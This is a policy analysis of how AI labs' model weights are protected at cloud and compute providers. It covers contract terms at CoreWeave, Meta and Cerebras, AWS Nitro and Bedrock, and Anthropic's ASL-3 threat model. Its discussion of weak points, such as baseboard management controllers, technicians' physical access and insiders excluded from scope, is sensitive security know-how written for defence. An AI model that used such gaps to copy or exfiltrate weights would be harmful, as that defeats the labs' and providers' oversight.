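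SOC 2 is an audit report designed by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants for companies that handle other companies' data. The provider describes its system and the controls it has chosen, and an accounting firm tests them against published criteria. The security criteria are compulsory, and the provider may add others, such as availability or confidentiality. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three months to a year. One criterion requires the provider to limit physical access to authorized people, but the provider decides how to do this, for example with a single badge reader or two staffed checkpoints.

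The agreement doesn't specify which International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard it means, but cloud companies usually mean ISO 27001, which covers how an organization manages information security. A company seeking certification has to identify its risks, decide how to treat them, and compare its choices with a list of 93 controls, 14 of them physical. It can leave out a control if it justifies the omission in writing. An outside body then audits the company and issues a certificate, which normally lasts three years, with yearly checks.

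Both standards are flexible because they have to suit many kinds of company. Neither specifies how strong an attacker the company must be able to stop, whereas RAND bases its security levels on this. A provider could hold both certificates and prepare only for ordinary criminals, even if its auditors missed nothing. Neither standard requires SL4 measures such as physical limits on outgoing data or vetting like that of nuclear weapons staff.

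The minimum can rise without a new contract, because CoreWeave has to follow industry standards as they change. If NIST or another recognized body published a standard for AI data centers and commercial clouds generally adopted it, CoreWeave would apparently have to meet it too, without OpenAI ordering it as an extra. This gives labs a reason to support the standards work that NIST and others have begun. But the contract compares CoreWeave with ordinary commercial clouds, so the minimum would rise only after those clouds had generally adopted a stricter standard.

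OpenAI might also benefit from the promise about other companies' data. If CoreWeave built stricter protection for a defense contractor, for example, OpenAI could argue that its data deserved the same. CoreWeave would probably reply that the contractor had paid for an extra feature, and it is unclear from the public text who would be right.

### Repairs, tests and notice of a breach

Clause 2(c) makes CoreWeave responsible for "smarthands" support, an industry term for technicians who handle equipment on a customer's behalf. CoreWeave's staff repair the servers and the network, under a ticket system and response times that the two companies agree on. CoreWeave gives OpenAI at least five business days' notice of ordinary planned maintenance, and at least 24 hours' notice if the planned work is critical.

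The agreement requires these technicians to have enough skill and experience, but the public text doesn't mention background checks on them. It refers to screening only as part of OpenAI's own procedures for protecting its accounts. Exhibit E may well include checks on CoreWeave's staff, which are common in security programs. Response times could still be a problem, because requiring two vetted people at every repair would make repairs take longer and leave OpenAI with idle chips while it waited.

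Some of the people on site may work for a company other than CoreWeave. Under clause 13(h), CoreWeave needs OpenAI's written approval, which can be an email, before it subcontracts any core part of the service to a company that isn't its affiliate. OpenAI can therefore refuse a subcontractor it distrusts, but the public text does not let it refuse individual technicians. The list of subcontractors OpenAI had already approved is redacted, so the public can't tell which landlords or repair firms were on it. CoreWeave is liable for its subcontractors' actions as if they were its own.

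OpenAI has an unusually broad right to test CoreWeave's defenses. Clause 4(b) lets it probe or try to break into CoreWeave's systems, including by intrusive methods, without permission in advance. NVIDIA's standard cloud terms (2024) allow a customer only limited testing, with written approval and in coordination with NVIDIA's security team. OpenAI must take reasonable precautions to keep a test from causing a real incident, and it can't claim compensation under the service guarantees for an outage it causes.

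It is less clear whether OpenAI could send a team to try to get past the guards. CoreWeave's "systems" include equipment and infrastructure, which could cover a building, but the clause's examples, such as scanning and malware research, are mostly about software. If a landlord owned the building, the team would presumably also need the landlord's consent. The public text contains no general right to inspect a site, although CoreWeave must provide information about its security standards on request. But the confidentiality clause covers information that either side learns "through inspection or observation", so the companies evidently expected some visits.

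OpenAI has to give its test results to CoreWeave, and they become CoreWeave's confidential information. If the tested system follows OpenAI's specifications, the results belong to both companies. These terms help CoreWeave fix weaknesses before attackers hear of them. They would also generally prevent OpenAI from warning another lab about a weakness it found at a site both labs use, or from publishing the results as evidence of its own security.

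Clause 4(h) requires CoreWeave to notify OpenAI in writing of any breach "without undue delay" after becoming aware of it. The exact time limit is redacted. CoreWeave must also preserve the evidence, cooperate with OpenAI's investigation and draw up a plan to prevent a repeat. OpenAI must report incidents to CoreWeave within 72 hours. The definition of an incident includes unauthorized entry to a subcontractor's facility connected with OpenAI's confidential information, so an intruder in a leased building could count even without proof that any data was taken.

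Quick notice is more useful for stolen passwords, which OpenAI could change within hours, than for stolen weights, which it could not take back. Notice would help if the theft was still in progress. The deadline starts only once CoreWeave knows about the incident, which may never happen if the thief is careful.

### Who would pay for stolen weights

Clause 8 caps most claims between the companies at a redacted amount. A separate cap, also redacted, applies if CoreWeave breaches the security standards. Companies often set such a cap higher than the general one, but the public text doesn't show whether these two did. Claims for gross negligence, willful misconduct or a breach of confidentiality have no cap.

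The kinds of loss OpenAI could recover matter as much as the caps. After a theft, its largest loss would probably be revenue, because competitors could offer the same model or learn from it. But for an ordinary breach of the security standards, clause 8(b) excludes lost revenue and other indirect losses from OpenAI's own claim. OpenAI could still recover fines, the cost of notifying people, and a year of credit monitoring for those affected. Those items suit a leak of personal data and would be a tiny part of the cost of losing a frontier model.

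OpenAI's lawyers would therefore try to show that the theft was a breach of confidentiality, because such a breach removes both the cap and the exclusion of lost revenue. Clause 6 requires CoreWeave to guard OpenAI's confidential information as carefully as its own most important secrets. CoreWeave could answer that this clause protects information OpenAI disclosed to it, and that storing the weights on rented machines did not disclose them. OpenAI would have a fairly good reply, because clause 8(b) mentions customer data that leaks through a breach of the confidentiality clause, so the companies must have expected customer data and confidential information to overlap. OpenAI would still have to show that CoreWeave had failed in its duty, not just that the weights were stolen.

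The agreement also leaves it unclear who would bear much of the financial loss if a bribed technician copied the weights, which is one of the cases a lab has most reason to fear. The technician's act would be willful misconduct, but the uncapped liability is for misconduct by CoreWeave or a subcontractor. A court might decide that an employee who committed a crime for private gain was not acting for the company. OpenAI would then need to prove something else, such as gross negligence in how CoreWeave supervised its staff.

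Outsiders might also sue OpenAI after a theft, for example if criminals used the stolen model against them. CoreWeave agrees in clause 9(a) to cover such claims to the extent that they arise from its own breach of the security standards, or from its negligence or misconduct. If both companies were at fault, each pays its share. Another set of CoreWeave terms, which does not name the customer, covers outsiders' claims over any security incident except to the extent that the customer caused it. These broader terms would be better for a customer if nobody could work out how the thief got in, because the May 2025 agreement would require evidence that CoreWeave had done something wrong.

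Liability may be most useful as a reason for CoreWeave to spend money on security. It is limited as compensation, since even an uncapped claim is worth only what CoreWeave can pay. OpenAI can also end the agreement for a serious breach that CoreWeave fails to fix within a redacted number of days. A serious security lapse could qualify, because CoreWeave promises throughout the contract to comply with the security standards. But if OpenAI later wanted SL4 protection, it could not end the agreement on this ground unless CoreWeave had already agreed to provide that protection.

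### How OpenAI could get stronger security

Under clause 4(g), any request for security stricter than the current standards counts as a request for a new feature. Clause 2(b) contains the rules for new features, which are quite favorable to OpenAI. CoreWeave has to provide the feature unless it is "technologically or commercially impracticable". OpenAI pays CoreWeave's costs for the feature plus a margin, which CoreWeave calculates much as it does for its other services. Both companies must sign a new order form or an addendum before the change takes effect.

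Suppose OpenAI wants to move one CoreWeave site from the SOC 2 minimum to physical controls like those in RAND's SL4. It asks for a separate room for the machines that hold weights, entry rules that stop one or two people from getting in without further approval, hardware that limits outgoing data, and much deeper vetting for everyone who enters.

The companies would first check whether Exhibit E or an existing order form already requires any of this. If not, CoreWeave would have to decide whether the request was "practicable", which the agreement doesn't define. CoreWeave could reasonably object that the building has no space for a separate room, that the landlord won't allow construction, or that it can't hire enough people who would pass the vetting. Some of these objections might apply to only part of the request, so OpenAI could end up with the data limits but not the room.

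If OpenAI disagreed with a refusal, the two companies would have to meet within 10 days to discuss a reasonable alternative. They are supposed to agree on one, but nobody has the power to choose one for them. OpenAI could sue in New York, where the agreement requires the companies to settle their disputes, and argue that the request was practicable. That would be slow, and OpenAI would be suing a company whose machines it still needed.

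Price seems a smaller obstacle. If the work cost CoreWeave $500 million and the margin were 20 percent (both figures are illustrative), OpenAI would pay an extra $600 million. That is less than 3 percent of the roughly $22.4 billion that its CoreWeave contracts were worth in September 2025. OpenAI could also lose the use of some machines during construction.

The addendum should state that the new controls are part of the "Security Standards". Clause 4(b) makes CoreWeave responsible for an incident only when it breaches those standards, which are defined as covering the existing safeguards, Exhibit E and industry norms. Controls that OpenAI buys as a new feature might not fall within that definition. CoreWeave could then breach the order form by breaking its promise about the separate room, and OpenAI would still be "solely responsible" for the stolen weights.

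OpenAI would also have to change the repair arrangements, because technicians who need an escort and a second approval can't work as quickly. CoreWeave would want longer response times, or relief from any penalties for slow repairs. If CoreWeave hired a specialist firm to guard the room, it would probably need OpenAI's approval. OpenAI would need an explicit right to inspect the room, since its existing right to test may cover only software.

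The agreement sets no deadline for any of this work. If it takes 18 months from the request to the day the room opens, AI time horizons could grow 32-fold in the meantime. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or five times in 18 months. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, so five more doublings would take them to about 860 hours, or five months of full-time work.

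That trend may slow, and 18 months is only an assumption. But if both are roughly right, by the time the room opened, it would hold a far more capable model than the one OpenAI had in mind when it ordered the work. A thief would have more to gain, and attackers would have better AI tools. OpenAI might by then want SL5 and have to start the process again. OpenAI would save much of this time by putting the controls in the order form for a site that CoreWeave had not yet built.

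### Meta's contract with CoreWeave

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta dates from December 2023, about 17 months before the OpenAI agreement, and gives Meta less power to raise security. If Meta asks for a new feature and CoreWeave considers it feasible, CoreWeave "may choose" to provide it for an additional fee. The published contract gives Meta no right to insist, whereas OpenAI can require CoreWeave to meet such a request unless it is impracticable.

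Meta's basic protection is also less specific. CoreWeave must meet "the standards of industry practice" and provide encryption for data in storage and in transit. It promises not to materially reduce the security of the service, but if it does, Meta can only end the contract and recover what it has prepaid. CoreWeave may look at Meta's data when necessary to provide the service, while its contract with OpenAI makes an exception only for legal demands. This is probably partly because Meta's agreement covers managed cloud services as well as plain infrastructure, so CoreWeave runs more of the software.

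Meta's agreement caps claims over security and privacy at a redacted amount, and it specifies that a breach of those terms is not a breach of confidentiality. After a theft, Meta therefore couldn't avoid the cap by arguing that the stolen weights were confidential information, as OpenAI might. Meta also couldn't normally recover lost revenue.

Meta got better terms than OpenAI on a few points. CoreWeave needs Meta's approval to subcontract any part of the service, not just the core parts. Meta can cut off CoreWeave's access to its data if it reasonably decides that CoreWeave has violated the agreement, or if CoreWeave doesn't cooperate with reasonable questions about its security practices. Meta can also end the agreement if a direct competitor buys CoreWeave.

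It is hard to know why OpenAI got stronger terms on most points. Meta may have cared less about theft when it signed in December 2023, because it had released the weights of its Llama 2 models for anyone to download that July. OpenAI may also have had more bargaining power in 2025, because it was spending billions of dollars with a young company that had just listed its shares. Whatever the reason, the two agreements show that CoreWeave's security terms are negotiable.

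### OpenAI's contract with Cerebras

Cerebras' *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026) includes a heavily redacted December 2025 agreement between OpenAI and the AI chipmaker Cerebras. Cerebras is to supply 750 megawatts of computing power in three steps by the end of 2028. The companies work more closely than in a bare-metal rental, since OpenAI provides its models to Cerebras, which hosts them on its own machines and helps adapt them to its chips.

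The Cerebras agreement makes the status of the weights clearer. It defines OpenAI's models as OpenAI's confidential information, even if they are unlabeled, so Cerebras could not argue that they were merely files OpenAI had stored. Cerebras must limit access to employees and contractors who need it, and its duty of confidentiality never ends for anything that qualifies as a trade secret. But Cerebras only has to protect the models as carefully as its own similar information, and with at least "reasonable care", while CoreWeave promised OpenAI the care it gives its most important secrets.

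Cerebras can also hire subcontractors, including the companies that own and run its data centers, without OpenAI's approval as far as the public text shows. Subcontractors must accept terms at least as strict as those that bind Cerebras. The two companies choose the data centers together, and these can include sites that OpenAI manages or controls. The contract also caps the number of data centers for each 250-megawatt step. The caps are redacted, and the companies may have set them for reasons of cost or performance, but they also limit how many buildings need to be guarded.

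OpenAI and Cerebras also agreed to negotiate a purchase of Cerebras hardware, either alongside the hosting service or in place of it. If OpenAI owned the machines and kept them at its own site, it could decide who guarded and repaired them. OpenAI could also request stronger security through the joint committee that handles major technical requests, and the companies would record any change in an addendum. CoreWeave must provide what OpenAI asks for unless doing so is impracticable, but the public text of the Cerebras contract contains no equivalent duty.

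| Term | OpenAI and CoreWeave (May 2025) | Meta and CoreWeave (December 2023) | OpenAI and Cerebras (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public minimum | CoreWeave's own practice; industry standards such as SOC 2 and ISO | Industry practice; encryption in storage and transit | "Appropriate" safeguards; details in an unpublished exhibit |
| Stronger security | CoreWeave must provide it unless impracticable, at cost plus a margin | CoreWeave may choose to provide it for a fee | By agreement |
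| Subcontractors | OpenAI approves those doing core work | Meta approves all of them | No approval in the public text |
| Cap on claims over security | Redacted; no cap for gross negligence, willful misconduct or breach of confidentiality | Redacted; a security breach does not count as a breach of confidentiality | Redacted, along with any exceptions |
| Sale of the provider | OpenAI may not unreasonably refuse consent; some terms redacted | Meta may leave if a direct competitor buys CoreWeave | OpenAI may leave if a named competitor buys Cerebras during a redacted period |

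### Unpublished exhibits and the hyperscalers' terms

The companies did not publish the security exhibit to any of the three agreements, so the actual requirements may be much stricter than the public ones. In OpenAI's agreement with CoreWeave, order forms and exhibits override the main text wherever they conflict. OpenAI could already be entitled to two locked doors, vetted technicians and inspections of each building without any of this appearing in the public text.

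The main text gives one clue to what the CoreWeave security standards contain. According to clause 2(d), which limits CoreWeave's right to suspend the service, the standards allow suspension at OpenAI's request. OpenAI could use this as an emergency stop, asking CoreWeave to shut off a site while someone was copying data from it. This suggests that the companies wrote at least some of the terms to deal with an attack in progress, rather than just attaching a list of certificates.

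A CoreWeave loan agreement reproduced by Boardroom Alpha refers to a master services agreement with OpenAI from March 7, 2025, two months before the published one, and to an amendment. The May contract is therefore not the only agreement between the two companies, and the earlier one may have different security terms for some of the machines.

The three contracts are also a poor guide to what Amazon, Google and Microsoft have agreed to. Anthropic did not file the cloud contracts it has with those companies, and the passage of SpaceX's prospectus that Willison quotes covers price and termination but not security. A hyperscaler depends less than CoreWeave on any single customer, so it has less reason to promise to build whatever security one customer asks for. But its ordinary security may exceed CoreWeave's minimum.

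## Technical documents: who controls the machines that hold the weights

The contracts mostly determine who pays after a theft. Providers' technical documents are better evidence of whether a provider's employee could copy the weights, which depends on how the lab hosts its model with the provider.

There are four main arrangements. A lab can rent bare-metal servers, as OpenAI does from CoreWeave. It can rent ordinary cloud servers through an account that it controls. It can hand a model to a managed model service such as Amazon Bedrock. It can also license the model to the provider, as OpenAI has done with Microsoft, which entitles the provider to hold a copy. Labs often use several of these arrangements for the same model at once.

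### Where Claude is available

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists where the company serves its models. Customers could use Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model at the time, through Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex, Microsoft's Azure or Anthropic's own service. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the older models were available through the same four channels, even though Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 needed ASL-3 protection and Haiku 4.5 did not.

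A few versions were less widely available. Fine-tuned models, which Anthropic or a customer has trained further for a particular use, were available only from Anthropic and on Bedrock. Claude Gov, a version for national security work, ran on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where every user must have at least a Secret clearance and work inside an accredited network. Anthropic did not monitor how those customers used it. Anthropic also kept some models for internal use, none of them more capable than Opus 4.6.

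The list shows where customers can reach Claude, which may differ from where its weights are. A cloud company can sell access to a model without holding a copy, by forwarding each request to machines that the lab runs. Anthropic's own service doesn't identify a location either, because it runs mostly on rented machines. So the list of four channels isn't enough to tell how many companies hold the weights.

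Amazon has since added newer models. AWS's *Data retention* covers Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. LiteLLM is a tool that connects programs to AI models, and *Amazon Bedrock Mantle*, part of its manual, also lists Claude Mythos Preview. The service also supports the latest GPT models, according to AWS's *Try the new console experience in Amazon Bedrock*. Two competing labs therefore depend on the security of the same Amazon service.

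### Bare-metal rental

Suppose OpenAI moves a new model to a CoreWeave server. OpenAI can encrypt the file before sending it and keep the key on its own system. The server starts with its built-in firmware, then loads an operating system that OpenAI chose. OpenAI's software fetches the key, decrypts the file and loads the weights into the AI chips' memory. CoreWeave needs no password for any of this software, and it has promised not to access the data.

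CoreWeave still runs the hardware underneath. Servers of this kind normally include a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the main board. An operator can use it to restart the machine or replace firmware, even while the main processor is off. Someone who misused it might be able to plant code that runs before OpenAI's operating system starts. The public text of the contract doesn't mention these controllers, but CoreWeave would find it very hard to maintain thousands of servers without them.

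OpenAI's best protection here is attestation. It can withhold the key from any server that doesn't first produce a signed report showing the expected firmware and software. This works only if the hardware supports attestation and the report covers the altered part.

Repairs are another risk. When a server fails, CoreWeave's technicians fix it or take it away. They can't read the disks without OpenAI's key, and ordinary memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so a running server is a better target than one removed for repair. CoreWeave may also install equivalent hardware without asking OpenAI, as long as the change doesn't weaken security, which CoreWeave would usually be the first to judge.

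OpenAI can log what happens in its software. CoreWeave may collect only operating data, such as uptime, error rates and security events, and these logs must not reveal OpenAI's data. CoreWeave must also watch for suspicious activity, including unauthorized entry to its facilities. The public text gives OpenAI no regular access to door records or camera footage, so OpenAI would have trouble finding an intruder CoreWeave missed.

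The contract also requires CoreWeave to follow a "zero retention policy" for deleted data. If CoreWeave ends the contract because of a breach by OpenAI, it must remove OpenAI's technology and confidential information before selling the servers or preparing them for another customer. OpenAI needn't rely on these promises for encrypted files, since it can destroy the key and leave any remaining copies unreadable.

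### Cloud servers in the lab's own account

A provider ordinarily has more control over a virtual machine than over a bare-metal server, because it also runs the hypervisor. Amazon engineer Liguori notes in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that typical commercial hypervisors give administrators full access to the system. Amazon launched its Nitro System in 2017 to take that access away from its own staff. Nitro now underlies all modern servers in EC2, Amazon's server rental service.

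Nitro has three main parts. Separate circuit boards called Nitro cards handle storage, networking and overall control of the server. A security chip protects the firmware from unauthorized changes. The hypervisor, which AWS describes as "deliberately minimized", has no login program or networking software.

An Amazon operator who needs to restart a server can't log in to it and must instead use the systems that manage EC2, which send a command to the Nitro Controller on one of the server's cards. The controller checks that the command is authentic and authorized before carrying it out. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* says that Amazon logs every such command. According to AWS, none of the available commands lets an operator read customer data on the server, and even the most senior operators can't bypass this restriction.

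Amazon also made it hard for an intruder to send data out through the controller. AWS's *Passive communications design* explains that the controller never opens an outgoing connection to the management network. Even its logs stay where they are until the management systems collect them. An outgoing connection would therefore be a clear sign of a bug or a break-in, and would set off an alarm.

When a customer rents a whole physical server from Amazon, there is no hypervisor, and the Nitro Controller manages the main board through the security chip and the baseboard management controller. Amazon's staff can still stop or reset the machine, but only through the Nitro Controller. Amazon describes a technical barrier here, whereas the public text of CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI relies on a promise.

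A lab that rents such servers can encrypt its stored weights and control the keys through Amazon's key management service or in dedicated hardware modules that Amazon also offers. It then starts a virtual machine from a software image it has prepared and measured. A Nitro component called NitroTPM signs a report of what the machine is running. AWS says this report can prove to anyone that the machine has only trusted software, drivers and startup code. If the report matches the lab's measurements, the lab's system releases the key, and the server decrypts and loads the weights.

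The lab can also lock its own staff out of the servers. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* describes software images that even the customer's engineers cannot log in to. A thief who stole an engineer's password could not then use it to log in to the server and copy the weights.

But this kind of attestation is a weak check on Amazon itself, because Amazon designs Nitro, writes its firmware and provides the signed report. The report is good evidence that nobody has changed the lab's software, as long as Nitro works as Amazon describes. A lab could keep its main key outside Amazon's cloud, but it would still have to send a usable key to the server to run the model.

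Some of the lab's defenses depend on the provider too. Anthropic uses cloud policies to stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside its protected area. It makes people with privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour and rejects sensitive requests from unapproved networks. These rules limit Anthropic's employees and anyone who steals their passwords. The provider's software enforces at least some of the rules, so a serious flaw in it could disable several defenses at once.

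Nitro limits remote access, but people still have to enter the building to repair the machines. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* says that guards control the perimeter and entrances with cameras, biometric checks and intrusion detection. Staff must pass two-factor authentication at least twice to reach the data center floor, which resembles RAND's SL3 rule of two locked doors or checkpoints. Amazon admits employees and contractors who have a business reason, escorts visitors and regularly audits records of employee entry. It keeps storage devices under its control until it has securely wiped or destroyed them.

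This description does not include the rule RAND wants at SL4, that someone else must approve each entry. It also gives the customer no part in choosing who goes in. The lab can see what happens in its own cloud account, but Amazon keeps the entry records and the log of its operators' commands.

### What NCC Group confirmed about Nitro

Amazon hired NCC Group, a British cybersecurity firm, to review Nitro in late 2022. In *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, Redford and Kuan (2023) examined seven claims and found that the design supported all of them. Under this design, Amazon's employees can't log in to the servers, and their administrative commands can't reach customer content. Employees also can't read encrypted storage or encrypted network traffic. Every administrative command requires permission and leaves a log entry. The servers run only tested and signed software,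 which no employee can install directly.

NCC Group is independent of Amazon and studied internal design documents, so its review is much better evidence than a marketing page. Its reviewers spent several weeks on discussion and analysis, including interviews with Nitro's lead engineer. They reported that Amazon's internal attack team regularly tests the monitoring of administrative commands, and that the monitoring works in these tests.

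But Redford and Kuan reviewed only Nitro's design. They did no hands-on testing and could not confirm that Amazon had built Nitro as its engineers described. They did not assess the hypervisor, the firmware, the Nitro cards, the physical security of the data centers, or how well Nitro would withstand an attacker with physical access to a server. Their conclusions therefore apply to operators who work through software, but not to technicians who can open the servers.

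Amazon limits how many servers an operator can affect in a given period, so a malicious employee could do only about as much damage as a small hardware failure. This works well against outages but does less to protect weights, because a thief needs only one copy of a model. The secrecy of the weights therefore depends on operators' commands being unable to read any server's memory. Customers can still choose unencrypted storage volumes, which Amazon's claim about storage does not cover.

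A change ordered by Amazon's management is harder to rule out than one made by a single dishonest employee. Several people write and approve Nitro's software, and Redford and Kuan concluded that one malicious operator or developer could not add an unauthorized feature. But Amazon controls the code, the approvals and the signing keys. If its executives chose, or were forced by a government, to add a command that reads memory, the servers could accept the new version as a normal signed update. NCC Group explicitly gave no assurance about later changes that Amazon might choose or have to make.

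Such an order seems unlikely. Many engineers would have to go along with it, and Amazon would risk the trust of all its cloud customers. The order would probably also breach a contract, since Amazon's service terms include the limits on operators (Wilson, 2026, *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*). But these obstacles are legal and commercial, and Nitro's design can't prevent Amazon, which controls it, from changing it.

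Wilson, an Amazon engineer, lists only one outside review of Nitro, the one from 2023. After that review, Amazon introduced attestation for ordinary EC2 servers in 2025 and added the Nitro Isolation Engine in 2026. The engine is a small program that keeps virtual machines apart on servers with Amazon's Graviton5 processors. Amazon's engineers wrote roughly 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof for it.

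The proof is strong evidence against some software flaws. It shows that one virtual machine can't read another's data through the operations it covers, which AWS describes as those that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. A lab that rents whole servers gains less from this than a bank that shares a server with other customers. The proof assumes that the hardware works correctly, so it gives no protection against a technician who tampers with the circuit board.

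### Amazon Bedrock

In a managed model service, the provider runs the model and the lab gives up direct control of that copy. Amazon uses a separate "model deployment account" for each company whose models it offers, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. The model's maker has no access to that account. When a customer sends a question to Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's software runs the model in that account and returns the answer.

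Many of Anthropic's rules about its own employees therefore don't extend to the copy on Bedrock. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to its weights, for example, but Amazon decides who can reach the deployment account. The separation also helps protect Amazon's copy, because neither a dishonest Anthropic employee nor a thief who took over an Anthropic engineer's account could get into it with an Anthropic account.

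Amazon has extended Nitro's approach to Bedrock through Mantle, the software that runs the models. In the December 2025 article *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, Amazon says that its operators cannot sign in to the underlying machines, which have no remote login tools and accept only signed software. NitroTPM provides signed measurements of the services that handle the weights. AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* confirms that all models on Bedrock now run on Mantle.

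Amazon makes these promises mainly to the people who use the models. It promises to keep operators away from "customer data", such as questions and answers, and mentions the weights only in connection with attestation. The same protections should also cover the weights while they are in use, because they are on the same machines. It is less clear who could access the stored file from which Mantle loads the weights, or whether the lab can see the signed measurements. Anthropic may have negotiated a right to see them, but Amazon's public description does not mention one.

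It is also unclear who owns the keys to the stored weights. Poolside, a smaller AI company, says its models are encrypted in their deployment account. For models that customers have fine-tuned, AWS lets the customer supply the key, but the customer must also give Bedrock permission to use it. The original weights are probably handled similarly. Bedrock has to be able to use the key whenever it loads the model, regardless of who formally owns the key.

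According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon also stores all questions and answers for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days, and its employees may read those that an automated filter flags. For OpenAI's closed models, Amazon stores only flagged traffic, for automated checks. It does not share any of these records with the labs, so Anthropic would depend on Amazon to notice if someone tried to imitate Claude by collecting millions of its answers through Bedrock.

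Anthropic still has some influence over how Amazon uses the records. AWS says Anthropic requires human review, so customers must agree to it before they can use either Fable model. Anthropic also decides which customers may ask for an exception.

The Fable rules show how quickly a provider can narrow a technical guarantee. In December 2025, Amazon said that Mantle gave its operators no technical means to see customers' questions and answers. It now says the zero-access design has exceptions for particular models. Amazon made the change openly and for a safety reason, and the change doesn't affect the weights. But a lab that relies on a similar guarantee for its weights would need a contract that requires Amazon to keep the design, or at least to give notice before changing it.

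### Claude on Google's and Microsoft's services

Anthropic's list does not show who controls the machines behind Vertex and Azure, so Amazon's answers may not apply there. Google's Access Transparency gives cloud customers a log of what Google's staff do with their data, while Microsoft's Customer Lockbox lets customers approve or refuse an engineer's request to see their data.

Both products are designed for cases where staff need access, which they sometimes will, whereas Amazon designed Nitro to give staff no means of access. A log or an approval request can still be valuable because the customer can inspect it. But the customer of a managed model service is whoever uses Claude, and Anthropic is the supplier, so these products would not necessarily show Anthropic who had handled the weights.

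A lab in this position could ask for its own version of such a log, recording each time anyone copies the stored weights, changes who can access them or opens a server running them. Google or Microsoft may already provide this under a private agreement.

### A model that the provider holds by right

CoreWeave rents servers to OpenAI and would break a promise if it looked at the weights on them. Microsoft, however, has a license to OpenAI's models through 2032 that gives it the right to use the weights. It may need to copy them between data centers, load them for its own products or adapt them to its own chips.

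The companies' announcements about the license cover rights, dates and payments, but not encryption keys or logins. Microsoft presumably encrypts its copy of the weights with keys it manages and runs the model on servers its own engineers administer. It could still keep nearly all of those engineers from accessing the weights. But Microsoft would decide how strictly to do this, and OpenAI would not have hired or vetted the people with access.

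OpenAI would also find it harder to withdraw Microsoft's licensed copy. OpenAI could delete its files from a bare-metal provider's servers and destroy the keys, but Microsoft keeps its licensed copy until the license ends, unless the contract lets OpenAI recall it because of poor security. OpenAI can use other clouds, but doing so doesn't remove the copies Microsoft already holds.

The table compares the four arrangements. The entries for Microsoft's license are mostly inferences from what a company needs to do to run a model itself.

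| | Bare-metal rental (OpenAI at CoreWeave) | Cloud servers in the lab's account (Amazon) | Managed model service (Amazon Bedrock) | License (OpenAI's models at Microsoft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the keys to stored weights | The lab, if it encrypts the files itself | The lab, usually through Amazon's key service | Not public, but Bedrock must be able to use them | Probably Microsoft |
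| Who can log in | The lab; CoreWeave controls the hardware underneath | The lab, unless it shuts out its own staff; no Amazon employee, by design | No Amazon operator, by design; the lab can't enter the account | Probably engineers whom Microsoft authorizes |
| Who can touch the server | CoreWeave's technicians and subcontractors | Amazon's employees and contractors | Amazon's employees and contractors | Staff of Microsoft, its contractors or its landlords |
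| Who sees the logs | The lab for its software; CoreWeave for the hardware and site | The lab for its account; Amazon for operators' commands and the site | Amazon, including stored questions and answers for some models | Probably Microsoft |
| What the lab can check | Its own software, and CoreWeave's systems through security tests | Its own software, through reports that Amazon's hardware signs | No direct view of the account; any audit rights are private | Whatever the unpublished contract allows |

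## What the labs say they defend against

Labs also describe which attackers their security is meant to stop. Anthropic's descriptions are detailed enough to show which attackers are out of scope, and a few passages cover its partners' facilities.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 protections

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not determined that the model needed them, but it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons that could cause mass casualties. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists the attackers the company planned to defend against, including activist hackers, organized criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and employees without access to the systems that process weights. The list includes state-backed hackers only if they use broad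 attacks that don't single out Anthropic.

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not cover states that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, or insiders who can get access to the systems that process weights. Despite the similar name, it is therefore narrower than RAND's SL3, which covers insiders.

Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls to reach this standard. Its security staff made up 5.2 percent of its employees, just inside the 5 to 10 percent it had expected to need.

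Anthropic considered six kinds of attack. It mentions compute providers mainly under supply chain attacks, where one example is an attack on a cloud company. Its examples of physical attacks are coercing employees and breaking into offices to steal devices or plant surveillance equipment. The physical defenses it describes include layered office security, guest management and secure destruction of storage media. It doesn't discuss intruders in data centers, where most copies of the weights are. Anthropic published only a selection of its measures, so it may have planned for this privately.

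Anthropic did set one rule for partners, that they must have "equivalent security controls". Its examples include multi-factor login, code review by several people, protection against insiders, audit logs, simulated attacks and approval before anyone gets access to a deployed model. This is a useful commitment, but the examples include no guards, locked rooms or supervised repairs. Anthropic also doesn't explain how it checks a partner's controls or what happens if they fall short. Controls equivalent to Anthropic's own would presumably not have to stop a state that targeted the partner.

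### How sophisticated insiders went out of scope

Anthropic had narrowed the standard shortly before first applying it. On May 14, 2025, it amended a footnote to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks. The footnote had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

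An insider counts as "sophisticated" here if their job comes with permanent access to systems that process weights, or the right to request temporary access, regardless of their hacking skill. The amendment therefore excluded the employees best placed to copy the weights. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* raises the disputed question of whether a provider's staff count as insiders too.

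According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's main worry at ASL-3 was that large numbers of people would use a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely through a universal jailbreak, a prompting technique that reliably gets around a model's safeguards, than through theft of the weights. It added that relatively few employees might be capable of stealing them.

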